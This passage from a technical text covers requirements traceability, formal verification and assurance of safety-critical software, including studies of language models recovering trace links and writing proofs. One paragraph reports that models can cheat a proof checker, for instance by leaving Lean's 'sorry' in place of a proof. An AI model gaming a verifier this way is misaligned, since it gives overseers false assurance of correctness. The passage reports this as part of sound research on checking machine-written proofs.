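| LLR-3: Take a picture every 0.5 seconds and deliver it within 0.1 seconds | X | X | | | | | `take_picture`, `deliver_picture` |
| LLR-4: Run the detector on each picture and set the detection flag to the result within 0.5 seconds | X | X | | | | | `scale_picture`, `run_detector`, `set_flag` |
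| LLR-5: Set the alert output to 0 when the detection flag has been 0 for 3 seconds | | X | | | | | `update_alert` |
| LLR-6: If no picture arrives for 2 seconds, set the camera fault flag to 1 | | | X | | | | `check_camera` |
| LLR-7: Every 0.4 seconds, copy the camera fault flag to the lamp output | | | X | | | | `set_lamp` |
| LLR-8: When the alert output changes to 1, write the date and time to the log | | | | X | | | `write_log` |
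| LLR-9: While the test button is down, set the alert output to 1 | | | | | X | | `read_test_button`, `update_alert` |
| LLR-10: Restart the software if the alarm stage has not reported for 1 second | | | | | | | `restart_if_stalled` |
| (none) | | | | | | | `skip_dark_pictures` |

In a table of this size, the empty column and the two rows without a mark are easy to see. With thousands of items, the analyst needs a query. Suppose the tool keeps a list called `links`, in which each entry has a parent (the upper item) and a child (the lower one). In SQL, the usual language for database queries, this finds high-level requirements with no design:

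`SELECT id FROM hlr WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT parent FROM links)`

The result is HLR-6. The analyst first checks whether the design already covers HLR-6 and only the link is missing, for example by searching the design for "light", "lux" and "dark". If the analyst finds nothing, the designer has to write the missing low-level requirements, or the owner of HLR-6 has to withdraw it and give a reason.

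To find functions with no requirement, the analyst turns the query round:

`SELECT id FROM functions WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT child FROM links)`

This returns `skip_dark_pictures`. The analyst looks up who added it and asks why. Dark pictures had caused false alarms during debugging, so a programmer wrote the function to drop them before they reach the detector. The detection flag then keeps its last value. If the lights fail while the zone is empty, the flag stays at 0 and the siren stays silent when someone walks in. `check_camera` reports no fault because the camera is still delivering pictures. The programmer must delete the function, or the designer must write a requirement for it that the safety engineers accept.

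The same query on the low-level requirements, with `llr` in place of `functions`, returns LLR-10, but this one is legitimate. Processors sometimes stall, and the designer chose to restart them automatically. The high-level requirements describe what the alarm does for the people in the warehouse and don't mention stalls, so LLR-10 has no source above it. The designer marks it as derived and records the reason.

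### Why derived requirements go back to the safety assessment

Safety engineers work out what harm could follow if each function in the system requirements fails. They can't have considered behaviour that a designer added later. LLR-10 makes the alarm restart itself. If a restart takes 4 seconds, a cart moving at 3 metres a second can travel 12 metres while the zone is unmonitored. But without the restart, a stalled alarm would stay silent until somebody noticed. The safety engineers might therefore accept LLR-10 on condition that the fault lamp stays on during a restart. That condition becomes a new high-level requirement, HLR-7, which needs its own design and trace links.

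Designers can also easily clear an item from the list of irregularities by labeling it "derived", so an auditor should read the recorded reasons. "The previous product had it" explains where a requirement came from but not why to keep it. If designers have marked a large share of the low-level requirements as derived, the high-level requirements are probably incomplete.

### Following a change through the links

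Engineers also use links for change impact analysis, which means working out what else a change affects. When someone edits an item, the tool marks each link to or from it as suspect until a reviewer has compared the two linked items again.

Suppose the warehouse buys faster carts, and the limit in HLR-1 drops from 1.9 to 1.4 seconds. The tool marks the links to LLR-1, LLR-3 and LLR-4. These allow up to 0.6 seconds for a picture to arrive, 0.5 for the detector and 0.4 for the alarm stage. The total is 1.5 seconds, so the design is now too slow. The designer shortens the interval in LLR-1 from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds, which reduces the total to 1.3, and lowers the alarm stage's allowance in ARC-1 to match. The programmer then changes the timer in `update_alert`.

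That edit also makes the links from `update_alert` to LLR-5 and LLR-9 suspect, although neither requirement has changed. LLR-5 specifies when the siren may stop, and the reviewer finds that the function times this by counting eight more readings after the first 0. At the old interval this took 3.2 seconds, but at the new one it takes 1.6, so the siren would stop too early and violate HLR-2. A reviewer who had looked only at HLR-1 and the items below it in the matrix could easily have missed this.

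The method depends on reviewers actually comparing the linked items. If the tool's history shows that one person cleared 200 suspect links in a minute, nobody reviewed them.

### What a link leaves out

Someone under time pressure could remove two of the irregularities in the matrix at once by writing a new requirement, LLR-11, "Discard any picture taken below 50 lux", and linking it to HLR-6 above and `skip_dark_pictures` below. The queries would no longer return HLR-6 or the function, and the links would look plausible because all three items are about darkness. But HLR-6 calls for a lamp, and nothing in the software would switch it on. A link records only that two items are related, so it does not show that the lower one satisfies the upper one.

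The remedy is to write down, for each upper requirement, why the items linked to it are together enough to meet it. Engineers call this a satisfaction argument. The argument for HLR-3 might read as follows.

- Claim: The fault lamp comes on within 5 seconds of a camera failure.
- Lower items: LLR-6 and LLR-7.
- Reasoning: After a failure, no more pictures arrive. The camera fault flag changes to 1 after 2 seconds, and the lamp follows at most 0.4 seconds later. The total of 2.4 seconds is below 5.
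- Assumption: A camera that has failed delivers no pictures.

The matrix shows nothing wrong with HLR-3, since both links are correct and both functions exist. To write the argument, however, its author has to state the assumption, and a reader who knows cameras will object that some freeze and keep sending the last picture. LLR-6 would then never take effect, and the detector would go on examining an old picture of an empty zone. The designer needs another requirement. Sensor noise makes successive pictures from a working camera differ slightly, so the requirement might be to treat four identical pictures in a row as a failure.

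Shankar and colleagues list ways in which a step in an assurance argument can fail. The list includes missing, incorrect or ambiguous requirements and assumptions, untrustworthy tools, terms with mismatched meanings, invalid justifications, incorrect designs and faulty code. Reviewers can also use it to check satisfaction arguments. In Shankar and colleagues' own method, engineers establish the high-level requirements from the properties of the architecture and the contracts of the components. This argument has the same structure as the one for HLR-3 and is written in a notation precise enough for tools to check.

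If a project doesn't have time to write one of these arguments for every requirement, it should start with the requirements whose failure could hurt someone and those that depend on several lower-level items.

### Why tracing fails in practice, and whether it helps

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Gotel and Finkelstein drew on studies with more than 100 practitioners to examine why projects struggle with tracing. They distinguished tracing a requirement forward into design and code from tracing it back to the people and reasons behind it. Most of the problems practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from neglecting backward tracing. The warehouse matrix has the same weakness. It covers everything below the high-level requirements but doesn't record why SYS-1 allows 2.0 seconds. If someone chose that limit for carts moving at 3 metres a second, no link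 would lead a buyer of faster carts to SYS-1. Each system requirement should therefore have a recorded source, a reason and the name of someone to ask.

Traceability also commonly fails because links aren't maintained. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, note that developers often postpone or skip updating links when code changes, so the links in industrial projects are frequently missing, incomplete or out of date. Trace information can be incomplete even where regulators prescribe it. In 2013, Mäder, Jones and colleagues reported significant gaps between the trace information prescribed for medical devices and what manufacturers had filed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

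*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports experimental evidence that good trace links help developers. In the experiment, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions (for example, about six tasks in ten solved instead of four). These figures don't include the effort of creating the links.

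*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) also describes a follow-up study of open-source projects, which found that traceability significantly affects the number of defects in a component. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a careful team may both keep better traceability links and write better code. Both studies concern people who write or change software, and neither measured how many gaps a safety analyst finds.

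### Recovering lost links with language models

If a project has no usable links, someone has to reconstruct them by comparing each requirement with every file. AI coding agents have made this more common, since the code they write typically comes without links to the requirements. Researchers have tried to automate the work for decades, first by matching words and now with large language models. They score the results with two measures:

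precision = correct links proposed / all links proposed

recall = correct links proposed / all true links

Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on three Java systems for which earlier researchers had published the true links: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (drones). They gave the model one requirement at a time, along with the complete code, and told it to prefer false positives to false negatives.

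| Dataset | Requirements | Code files | True links | Found | Missed | False links proposed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | 58 | 116 | 308 | 269 | 39 | 872 | 23.6% | 87.3% |
| iTrust | 131 | 226 | 286 | 245 | 41 | 1,874 | 11.6% | 85.7% |
| Dronology | 57 | 184 | 393 | 274 | 119 | 1,225 | 18.3% | 69.7% |

Precision averages 17.8% and recall 80.9%. An older method first picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, then asks the model about each. With GPT-5 it reached 43.6% precision but 42.3% recall. On Dronology, the first step selected the right file for only 44.8% of the true links, so the model could not find the rest. In a third method, one copy of the model argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. This method raised precision to 24.5% but lowered recall to 71.0%. On Dronology it halved the number of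 proposed links that people would have to check, but missed 76 more true links.

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight. For precision P and recall R,

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R).

For eTour, this gives 5 × 0.236 × 0.873 / (4 × 0.236 + 0.873) = 0.57. With a more cautious prompt, the same model missed 120 links instead of 39 but proposed far fewer false ones, so its score rose to 0.60. Anyone choosing a tool for safety work should therefore ask for the number of missed links as well as the score.

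Other recent studies traced links between different kinds of documents. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini with two worked examples in the prompt. *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025) used GPT-4o to trace requirements to individual lines of code.

| Study | Task | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Requirements to design | CM1 (aerospace) | 40% | 82% |
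| Alturayeif and colleagues | Use cases to test cases | EasyClinic (healthcare) | 58% | 93% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Use cases to interaction diagrams | EasyClinic (healthcare) | 89% | 80% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Requirements to regulations | CCHIT (healthcare) | 41% | 84% |
| *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* | Requirements to lines of code | Five small games | 67% | 79% |

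In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), precision was high but recall ranged from 47% to 75%, and models sometimes produced links to code that was not in the files they were given. Newer models may do better on all these tasks. But several of the datasets have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them and could do worse on a company's private code.

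The false links tend to look plausible. Alturayeif and colleagues describe a requirement that the software fill a ring buffer (a block of memory that programs reuse in a circle) with data for other tasks. The model linked it to a design passage about how to tell when a ring buffer is full or empty. When the researchers asked whether the design "directly" fulfils the requirement, precision on their trial data rose from 38% to 49%, and recall stayed at 56%. But a prompt that works for one model may fail with another. A small Llama model, given a later prompt with the same word, rejected nearly every pair and found only 6% of the true links.

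Missed links can also be explained. In one eTour example, where a tourist submits feedback about a site, GPT-5 with the cautious prompt missed two of the six files involved. One file contains none of the expected words, such as "feedback" or "visit", and only 30 of the other file's 281 lines concern the task. Banerjee and colleagues also found that 97 of 105 use cases in iTrust describe only part of a feature, so the words that would identify the right file may be in a different use case. Wrong comments also mislead the model, such as one in eTour that was badly translated from Italian and states the opposite of what the code does.

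Language models might also check links that people have already recorded. *TVR* (2025), a study of automotive requirements, tried this without giving the models any examples, and the results were poor. One model accepted fewer than 1% of the valid links. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the study recommends more elaborate prompts.

### What 80% recall means for a safety audit

Suppose a supplier has lost its traceability links and recovers them with a tool that has 80% recall and 18% precision. The system has 100 requirements with five true links each, or 500 in all. The tool proposes about 2,200 links, of which 400 are true. At two minutes per proposal, engineers need about 74 hours to check the list and reject the roughly 1,800 false links. They still won't find the other 100 true links, because the tool did not propose them.

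These omissions are hard to notice afterwards. If the tool misses links at random, it has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of finding all five links of a requirement, so about 67 of the 100 requirements would lack at least one link. But the chance that it finds none of the five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the query for requirements with no links would almost certainly return nothing. In reality the omissions cluster in features that are spread over many files, so more requirements would be complete and the others would lack more links. In either case, an engineer who changes a requirement and follows its links will overlook one in five affected places on average.

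A false link can hide the fact that nobody implemented a requirement. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) states that a missed link is typically worse than a false one, which is reasonable for maintenance. In a safety audit, however, a false link can be just as harmful if a tired reviewer accepts it. The link between HLR-6 and the function that skips dark pictures is the kind of false link that a tool would propose.

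The auditor should also ask how the supplier knows that recall is 80%. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the true links, which a project that needs the tool doesn't have. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports no recall for its tracing experiments for this reason. A supplier can estimate recall from a sample by having two engineers trace 30 randomly chosen requirements by hand, without seeing the tool's results. If they find 150 links and the tool found 120 of those, its estimated recall is 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 73% to 86%. The range is somewhat wider if the missed links cluster.

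The same tool is much more useful to a team that recorded its links during design. If the engineers forgot 25 of 500 links, a tool with 80% recall would propose about 20 of them. It will probably find fewer, since links that people overlook are often hard for a model to find too. The engineers still have to sort through the false proposals, but any true link they find is a gain, and the links they recorded themselves don't depend on the tool. *ReqToCode* (2026) makes the related point that every recovery method works after the fact, and so proposes building links into the structure of the code.

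## Proving that a design meets its specification

When a satisfaction argument is written in plain English, its readers have to notice any missing step themselves. If engineers write the argument in mathematical notation, a program can check every step and will reject the argument if the arithmetic is wrong, even when all the trace links are in place.

### Requirements that no program can meet

Before there is any code, engineers can check the requirements against each other. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one combination of input and output satisfies all of them. This is a weak condition, because a product has to deal with every input that arrives. A set is realisable if some program can satisfy it whatever the inputs are. If R(x, y) means that output y meets all the requirements for input x, then

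- consistent: R(x, y) holds for some x and some y;
- realisable: for every x, there is a y for which R(x, y) holds.

Two low-level requirements in the warehouse matrix are consistent but not realisable. LLR-5 sets the alert output to 0 when the detection flag has been 0 for 3 seconds, and LLR-9 sets it to 1 while the test button is down. A program can meet both while the button is up. But when a supervisor tests the siren in an empty zone, as they usually would, LLR-5 requires 0 and LLR-9 requires 1. The trace links for both are correct. The high-level requirements don't conflict, so the designer can fix this by adding "and the test button is up" to LLR-5.

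A program also has to choose its output before it receives the next input. The requirement "Switch on the fault lamp 5 seconds before the camera fails" is logically consistent, but no program can meet it, because the program would have to know about the failure before it happens.

### Refinement

A design refines a specification if everything the design can do is something the specification allows. If Beh(X) is the set of all possible behaviours of X, each of them a sequence of events, this means

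Beh(design) ⊆ Beh(specification).

A specification may leave choices open, and the design may narrow them. HLR-1 allows the alert output to come on at any time up to 1.9 seconds after entry, so a design that needs at most 1.6 seconds refines it. The design with LLR-2 does not refine it, because that design can take 2.1 seconds. If the code refines the design and the design refines the specification, then the code refines the specification, so checking each level against the one above it is enough.

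The two levels often use different terms, for example when a specification mentions seconds and the code counts readings. Engineers then define an abstraction function, abs, which translates each state of the lower level into a state of the upper one. A step i in the code correctly implements a step I in the specification if, for every state s of the code,

abs(i(s)) = I(abs(s)).

Taking the step in the code and then translating the result into the specification's terms gives the same result as translating first and then taking the step in the specification. The function `update_alert` counts the readings since the flag returned to 0. Each reading stands for 0.4 seconds, so abs(c) = 0.4c, where c is the count. Taking the step in the code first gives 0.4(c + 1). Translating first gives 0.4c, and the specification then adds 0.4 seconds, which brings it to the same total. When the programmer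 shortened the interval between readings to 0.2 seconds, the second result became 0.4c + 0.2, but the first stayed at 0.4c + 0.4 because the code still treated eight readings as 3.2 seconds. The two results no longer matched, so a proof tool would have rejected the change at once.

*Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (Miller) reports that the avionics company Rockwell Collins used this equation in 1993 and 1994 to check a processor called the AAMP5. The upper level described each instruction as a programmer sees it. The lower level described the microcode, the sequence of small steps that carries out the instruction inside the chip. The team found two errors just by writing the specification, which exposed ambiguities in the informal description. The proofs then revealed two more, which colleagues had planted as a test. The team proved 11 instructions correct, taking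 308 hours each. On the next processor, it proved 57 at about 38 hours each. That processor was simpler, and its designers had made it easy to verify, so experience and reusable material explain only part of the saving.

### Contracts, and an alert that comes too late

Most systems consist of several components, often from different suppliers. A contract for a component is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees. The component satisfies the contract if G holds in every behaviour in which A holds. If A fails, the component may do anything. To show that the components together satisfy the contract of the whole system, engineers must prove two kinds of statement, called proof obligations.

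1. The assumption of each component follows from the system's assumption and the guarantees of the other components.
2. The system's assumption and all the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee.

The first kind needs care when two components each rely on the other's guarantee, because the argument may then be circular.

Suppose the company builds a second obstacle alarm with parts from three suppliers. SYS-1 still applies, so the siren must sound within 2.0 seconds. Let e be the time an obstacle enters, p the time a picture of it reaches the detector, d the time the detection flag changes to 1, and s the time the siren sounds.

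| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | An obstacle enters at e, in light of at least 50 lux | p ≤ e + 0.8 |
| Detector | A picture showing the obstacle arrives at p | d ≤ p + 0.9 |
| Alarm | The flag changes to 1 at d | s ≤ d + 0.5 |
| Whole system | An obstacle enters at e, in light of at least 50 lux | s ≤ e + 2.0 |

The traceability matrix has no gaps, since SYS-1 has a link to each of the three contracts and each contract has a link back. Every supplier can test its own part successfully. The assumptions also fit together, because the detector assumes what the camera guarantees and the alarm assumes what the detector guarantees. The second obligation remains. Substituting the first guarantee into the second, and the result into the third, gives

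s ≤ e + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = e + 2.2.

The system's guarantee therefore follows only if 2.2 ≤ 2.0, which is false. A tool would report the failed obligation with the counterexample e = 0, p = 0.8, d = 1.7 and s = 2.2. In this case, all three suppliers have kept their contracts, but the siren is 0.2 seconds late.

The alarm is the easiest part to speed up. It reads the flag every 0.4 seconds and the siren needs another 0.1. If it reads the flag every 0.2 seconds instead, its supplier can guarantee 0.3 seconds, and the obligation becomes 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.0 ≤ 2.0, which is true. This leaves no margin for delays that the contracts omit. Shortening the interval also made the first alarm's siren stop too early, so the engineers have to repeat the refinement proof for the 3-second rule.

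Such sums are correct only if they include the time data spends waiting between stages. In the DesCert project, Shankar and colleagues derive these delays from general theorems about programs that run periodically and exchange messages. By one theorem, a message is at most D + T old when its receiver processes it, where D is the longest delivery time and T is the sender's longest period. For the first warehouse camera, with a period of 0.5 seconds and a delivery time of 0.1, this gives the 0.6 seconds in ARC-1. By another theorem, a receiver can conclude that the sender has failed if no message arrives for k of the receiver's periods, provided that k times the receiver's shortest period exceeds D + T. If the receiver runs every 0.4 seconds, two periods are enough, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. The 2-second wait in LLR-6 before reporting a camera fault could therefore be much shorter.

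### Proving code against low-level requirements

In a contract for a piece of code, the assumption is a precondition and the guarantee is a postcondition. LLR-1 might become:

- Precondition: `detection_flag` is 0 or 1.
- Code: `if detection_flag == 1: alert_output = 1`
- Postcondition: if `detection_flag` is 1, then `alert_output` is 1.

A proof tool checks each path through the code. If the flag is 1, the code sets the output to 1 and the postcondition holds. If the flag is 0, the postcondition holds whatever the output is. The proof succeeds, but it would also succeed for a program containing only the line `alert_output = 1`, which sounds the siren for ever. The contract is too weak because it does not restrict the output when the flag is 0.

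Airbus uses proofs of this kind in place of some unit tests for critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions. An engineer then writes the code in C, and a tool tries to prove that every function meets its requirements. The high-level requirements remain informal, so Airbus still tests the integrated software. Moy and Ledinot report that the proofs take less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool can repeat them after each change.

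### Three kinds of proof tool

In theorem proving, an engineer constructs a mathematical proof that the design has a required property, with the help of a program that checks each step and fills in the easy ones. The proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as messages of any length. But if the engineer finds no proof, it may be unclear whether the property is false or just hard to prove.

The main limit of model checking is the number of states the tool must search. Each additional yes/no variable can double it, and a 32-bit counter can multiply it by more than four billion. Many tools therefore use formulas that each represent a large set of states. Rockwell Collins used one of these tools to check software that selects the information shown on an aircraft's cockpit displays. Miller reports that the largest of the software's five components had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. The engineers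 checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions.

In another project, on the logic that selects an aircraft's flight modes, the model checker found 17 errors. The product's engineers judged that tests and inspections could have missed 13 of them. These are the company's own assessments. Both programs were also well suited to the method because they used almost only yes/no values and short lists of options. The team generated the model automatically from the design files that also produced the code, so the developers could check the required properties after every design change. This practice also applies to other kinds of program.

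Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations, such as ranges, and follows these through the code. It can show that a program will never divide by zero or go past the end of an array, and engineers don't have to write contracts for it. However, the approximations can cause false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 255, and a program divides by x − x + 1, which is always 1. A simple analyser treats the two occurrences of x separately, calculates a range from −254 to 256, and warns of a division by zero that can't happen.

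The aircraft manufacturer Dassault has tried this method on flight control software for its Falcon jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of a few hundred assertions, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. The setup took about one person-month, roughly the time the method then saved in manual analysis on each software release.

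| Method | What a positive result guarantees | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | The property holds in all cases of the model, even infinitely many | Expert time | The engineer finds no proof and may not know why |
| Model checking | The property holds in every reachable state of the model | Building the model, then computer time and memory | The model has too many states and the tool gives no answer |
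| Abstract interpretation | The code has no errors of a given kind, for any input within the stated ranges | Adapting the tool to the program | The tool reports too many false alarms |

Researchers also apply such methods to trained networks. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that exact methods do not scale to large networks and approximate ones can raise false alarms.

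### When a proof can replace a review or a test

Before DO-333, a developer of airborne software who wanted credit for a proof had to justify it as an alternative method. NASA notes that this is no longer necessary. The developer still has to meet conditions, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues, as members of the drafting group, listed in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* in 2010, while the supplement was in preparation.

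- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
- The method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The developer has written down and justified every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can deliver.
- If someone has translated a requirement from ordinary language, a review or analysis shows that the formal version is at least as strict as the original.

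A proof can show that the design complies with the high-level requirements, but it cannot show that a derived requirement has a good reason to exist, so reviewers still have to check that themselves.

Replacing tests with proofs is harder, because tests run the finished program while most proofs are about source code, so the developer must also show that the compiler preserves the proved properties. Airbus does this by analysing the code that its compiler generates. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main means of verifying the executable program.

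When developers rely on tests, they also have to measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. This measure doesn't apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot describe.

| Activity | What the developer must show | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | The proof fully covers each requirement, and its assumptions are justified | Someone has measured the camera's 0.1-second delivery time |
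| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | The contract for LLR-1 fails because it specifies nothing for a flag of 0 |
| Data flow | The code has no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs | The alert output doesn't depend on the log |
| Extraneous code | A review finds no code without a requirement | The reviewer asks about `skip_dark_pictures` |

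The second activity would catch the siren that never stops, but no formal method can detect that a whole requirement is missing. If nobody had thought of camera failures, the remaining requirements could still specify an output for every input they mention.

### From requirements to code in DesCert

The methods described so far each cover one step between levels. Shankar and colleagues combine them into one workflow.

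1. Engineers write the high-level requirements in CLEAR, a restricted language with a precise meaning. A tool searches them for conflicts and gaps.
2. They separately write down properties that the requirements should ensure, and check these with the model checker Sally.
3. They describe the architecture in a language called Radler. The theorems about message delays then supply its timing properties.
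4. They give each component a contract and derive the software specification from the contracts and the architecture.
5. They analyse the code against its contracts and for general errors. One tool labels values by what they represent, so that a programmer can't use airspeed where the design calls for ground speed.
6. The build system creates the executable program and adds monitors that check the assumed message delays during operation.

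To prove a statement about the whole product, engineers also need models of its surroundings, sensors, actuators and operator. In the warehouse, the sensor model would have to include how often the detector recognises an obstacle, and that figure can't come from proofs about the ordinary software.

The project's main example was a module that detects failures in a small drone and starts a recovery action. Bhatt, Ren and colleagues report in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* that they have since applied the workflow to a large defence avionics platform.

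### Proofs about the hand-written parts of AI systems

Many AI systems contain decision rules written by people, and engineers can prove properties of these rules even when other parts of the system are trained. Gwendolen is a programming language for such rules, and its programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans, such as "if you believe that an obstacle is ahead, stop". The *Symbolic AI* section of an outline safety argument for a robot describes how to verify collision avoidance in this language. Engineers translate requirements in structured English by hand, once into the Gwendolen program and once into a model for verification. They compile the program and check it with an extended version of Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA. They then test timing and similar properties on the robot.

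The outline is a template for others to complete, with a blank for the name of the hardware. Its claim of an end-to-end proof from requirements to target code is too strong, because the two translations are manual. If the English text contains the word "near" and the same engineer takes it to mean 1 metre in both translations, the check passes even if the author meant 3 metres. The proof also concerns the program's beliefs. If a trained detector misses a pallet, the program has no belief about an obstacle, and the robot keeps driving while following its verified rules.

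Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, worked through an illustrative design for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility. A safety monitor called the safety wrapper receives each movement command and can block it. The wrapper has three modes. The robot moves at full speed in Patrol, slowly in Caution when the radiation exceeds one threshold, and not at all in Emergency Retrieval when it exceeds a higher one.

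The team modelled the robot in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software, and wrote its requirements as refinement statements. One of them allows only behaviours in which each radiation reading leads to the matching speed command (2 for safe, 1 for warning and 0 for critical). A wrapper that froze after a critical reading would still pass this type of refinement check, because it would send no wrong command. So the team also checked that the wrapper can never get stuck, and the model checker confirmed this for all 209 states.

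The team built a second model in PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an event is. In this model, each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. A full route has four moves, so the risk per mission is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The team chose the 1% for illustration, and a real robot would need a measured value. Neither model contains a trained component, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave adding one for future work.

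### What remains open after a proof

The specification may be wrong. One of the PRISM properties for the nuclear robot has the description that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

`P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]`

where `F` means "at some time", `rad=1` is a warning reading and `sw=1` is Caution mode. It therefore requires that at some time, with probability 1, the robot is in Caution mode during a warning reading. On a mission without any radiation, this is false even though the robot has done nothing wrong. And a robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next would satisfy it. A formula closer to the description would be

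`P>=1 [ G (rad=1 => F sw>=1) ]`

where `G` means "at all times". It requires that every warning reading leads to Caution mode or, if the radiation becomes critical, to Emergency Retrieval. A model checker evaluates either formula without complaint, so someone has to compare the formula with the sentence it stands for. A good way is to describe one behaviour that should pass and one that should fail, and try both.

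The assumptions may also be false. Rockwell Collins proved that another of its processors keeps separate programs from interfering with each other, but the proof was about a hand-built model and relied on that model matching the microcode. Miller reports that a team including evaluators from the US National Security Agency compared the two line by line to check that the model left nothing out and added nothing, and that this was the most time-consuming part of the review. An auditor should ask for a list of assumptions with the evidence for each, and should be suspicious if the list is empty.

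Finally, the proof tool is a program and may have faults of its own. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-330, for showing that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose. A NASA-funded study examined soundness problems in formal tools and simulated the DO-330 process for two existing sets of tools. Checking the result is often easier than checking the tool, because a second program can usually check a finished proof quickly, even if the proof was hard to find. In the processor project, the certification authorities repeated the proof at their own facilities with a trusted copy of the tool.

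### Specifications and proofs written by language models

The cost of expert time has kept formal proof out of most software projects, and language models could reduce it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models can write a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification required the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. If the proof checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all.

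Models without special training succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The tasks also differed between languages, and most involved only one function. The best success rate on the easier problem of proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% within about a year. These results date from September 2025, so newer models probably do better.

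A proof checker makes it fairly safe to accept a proof from an unreliable source, such as an AI model, because a wrong proof doesn't pass. However, a model can still get around the check. In Lean, for instance, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Bursuc and colleagues had to search the answers for this and similar tricks.

No such checker exists for the specification. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate many specifications from one formal language to another and to compare each translation with its source. When they read a random sample themselves, they still found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, while others came from incomplete specifications that people had written. A model given the weak contract for LLR-1 could return the program that sounds the siren for ever, with a valid proof. Such a result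 may be worse than no proof, because people will test the program less.

Bhatt and colleagues have built a prototype in which a language model drafts requirements in CLEAR from informal text. Engineers can review each requirement on its own. The DesCert tools search the requirements for conflicts and gaps, and check the whole set against properties the engineers have specified separately. Engineers should keep writing the properties themselves, because a model that wrote both the requirements and the properties could make the same mistake in both.

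People who use machine-written proofs should spend the time they save on reading the specification. They can also test the specification by asking a model for the shortest program that satisfies it. If that program is obviously useless, the specification is missing a condition. Another test is to run the proved program on tests that the model has not seen, as Bursuc and colleagues did for some of their Lean tasks. If a program with a valid proof fails a correct test, the most likely cause is a fault in the specification.

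## Where the checks fail on a trained neural network

A team could use the proof methods above to show that every loop in the warehouse detector's inference code stays within its arrays and every sum is correct, but this would leave the weights unchecked. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) observe that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that nobody can directly understand the parameters mathematically.

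Checking the code is still worthwhile. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, ran a commercial static analysis tool on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They found memory errors that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights. They also found that one part of a webcam demonstration might overwrite a picture while another part was reading it, which could make the detector miss an object. Ordinary code analysis finds such defects, but it does not show whether correctly loaded weights recognise a person.

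### Randomness is not the reason

The warehouse detector has frozen weights and no step that involves chance, so it normally gives the same score if it receives the same picture twice. People often say that nobody can trace a neural network because it behaves randomly, but that explanation does not fit this detector. Zietsman (2026), for example, argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because these are non-deterministic. Part of his evidence is that language models may choose their words by sampling, which means partly by chance.

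Training usually involves chance, because the algorithm starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures, but this only affects which network it produces. Parallel hardware can also add numbers in a different order on each run, which can slightly change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair it adds first. This difference matters only if a score is extremely close to the limit for raising the alarm, and engineers can prevent it by keeping the order the same on every run.

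Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the outputs of trained models as neither random nor unpredictable, since they follow the statistical patterns in the training data. A frozen network's outputs are not random, but the claim that they are not unpredictable needs qualifying, because engineers usually can't tell what a network will do with an unfamiliar picture until they run it.

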